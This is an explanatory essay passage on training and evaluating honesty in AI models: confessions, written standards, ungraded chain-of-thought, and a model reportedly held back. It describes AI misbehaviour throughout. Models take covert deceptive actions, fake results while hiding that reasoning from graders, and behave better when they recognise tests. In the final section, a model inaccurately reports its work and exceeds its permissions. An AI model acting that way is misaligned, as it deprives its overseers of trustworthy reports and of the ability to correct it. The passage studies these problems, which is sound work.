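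*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training adjusts the same weights (the model's internal numbers) that produce ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. It proposes training honest reporting into an add-on instead, which developers switch off while the model answers. Training the add-on then can't change the answers, but developers still have to decide which of its reports to reward.

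Other work in 2026 shows how unreliable self-reports can be, though none of it repeats OpenAI's training. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a report that a model was prompted to write together with its answer. The report mirrored the answer instead of correcting it. Unlike in OpenAI's method, the model had no special training and wrote both texts in one go. Either difference might explain the result, which the study presents as a single case.

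*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested confessions to 14 hidden quirks that researchers had given to models. Confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model that had learned from a harmless teacher also "confessed" to specific, sinister goals that nobody had given it, and the details largely followed the question. A person's admission against their own interest usually sounds credible, but a language model's may just be the kind of text that the question prompts.

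A report succeeds here if a judge accepts it, so a false report passes whenever the judge finds it more convincing than the truth. The judge doesn't compare the report with a known outcome, as a proper scoring rule would, so the method can be used on many more tasks but depends on the judge's verdict.

### Standards that ask for honesty when it doesn't pay

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 rules out even white lies, such as telling a friend that you love a present you dislike. It makes honesty almost an absolute rule, though Claude may keep its opinions to itself. The constitution uses "truthful" to mean sincerely asserting only what one believes, which Evans and colleagues call honesty.

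Anthropic wants Claude to be honest partly because it regards honesty as central to human ethics, and partly because it thinks people will increasingly need to trust what AI systems tell them. Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

The practical reason for honesty, that discovered lies destroy trust, has the same weakness as the claim that following evidence is useful as a general rule. The woman who asked whether an earlier call to the doctor would have saved her father never looks at his records. It would be hard to explain what was wrong with deceiving her if the practical reason were the only one, but the moral reason applies even if nobody finds out.

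OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also includes a default rule against misleading users. The rule covers false statements and deliberately omitting facts that would change a user's understanding, so it rules out much paltering too.

A company's reasons for wanting honesty don't determine what training rewards. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write training examples and to rank possible answers, so the result depends on which answers the ranking model judges to fit the text. If that model fails to recognise a lie, training may reinforce the lie.

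Some evidence suggests that teaching a model a written standard can work. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers trained two models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. The rate of "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

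Adding an instruction to be honest seems to do much less. *Trilemma* (2026) placed AI agents in situations where honesty conflicted with completing a task or keeping a secret. One extra paragraph asking for honesty wasn't enough to resolve the conflict.

A model might be honest because it has learned to care about the reasons in such a document, or because training rewarded answers that a judge considered honest. Kelly's example of the office light suggests that a reward could produce a model that is honest for reasons other than the reward. It could also produce one that is honest only when it expects a judge to notice.

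### Reasoning that graders don't see

Reading a model's reasoning is one way to find out which kind of model training has produced, provided that the model hasn't learned to write its reasoning for an audience. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for the documentation OpenAI thinks developers should complete before continuing the reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

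Developers reward a confession for honesty, but under this guideline they don't reward the reasoning for how it reads. Barak and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, since a confession covers only what developers thought to ask about, while the reasoning may reveal a problem nobody anticipated. When they gave an automated monitor the confession instead of the reasoning, it was often worse at detecting what had influenced an answer, although many of those tests concerned hints and biases rather than wrongdoing.

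If a grader penalised a model for writing "I will fake this result", the model might stop faking results, or it might keep faking them and stop writing that sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader will score or reward the model. This reasoning is some of the most direct evidence that a model is trying to predict its evaluator, and developers would lose that evidence if training taught the model to leave the reasoning out.

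OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in some of the training of recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor.

### The model that OpenAI held back

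Also on 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short partly in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

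These accounts suggest that becoming better at a task doesn't make a model better at reporting how it did the task, but they don't give the rates of deception or say whether OpenAI had trained the model to confess. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was more capable at complex work and less likely to leave it unfinished, but less reliable when it explained what it had done. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, confirms that the company held the model back and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.
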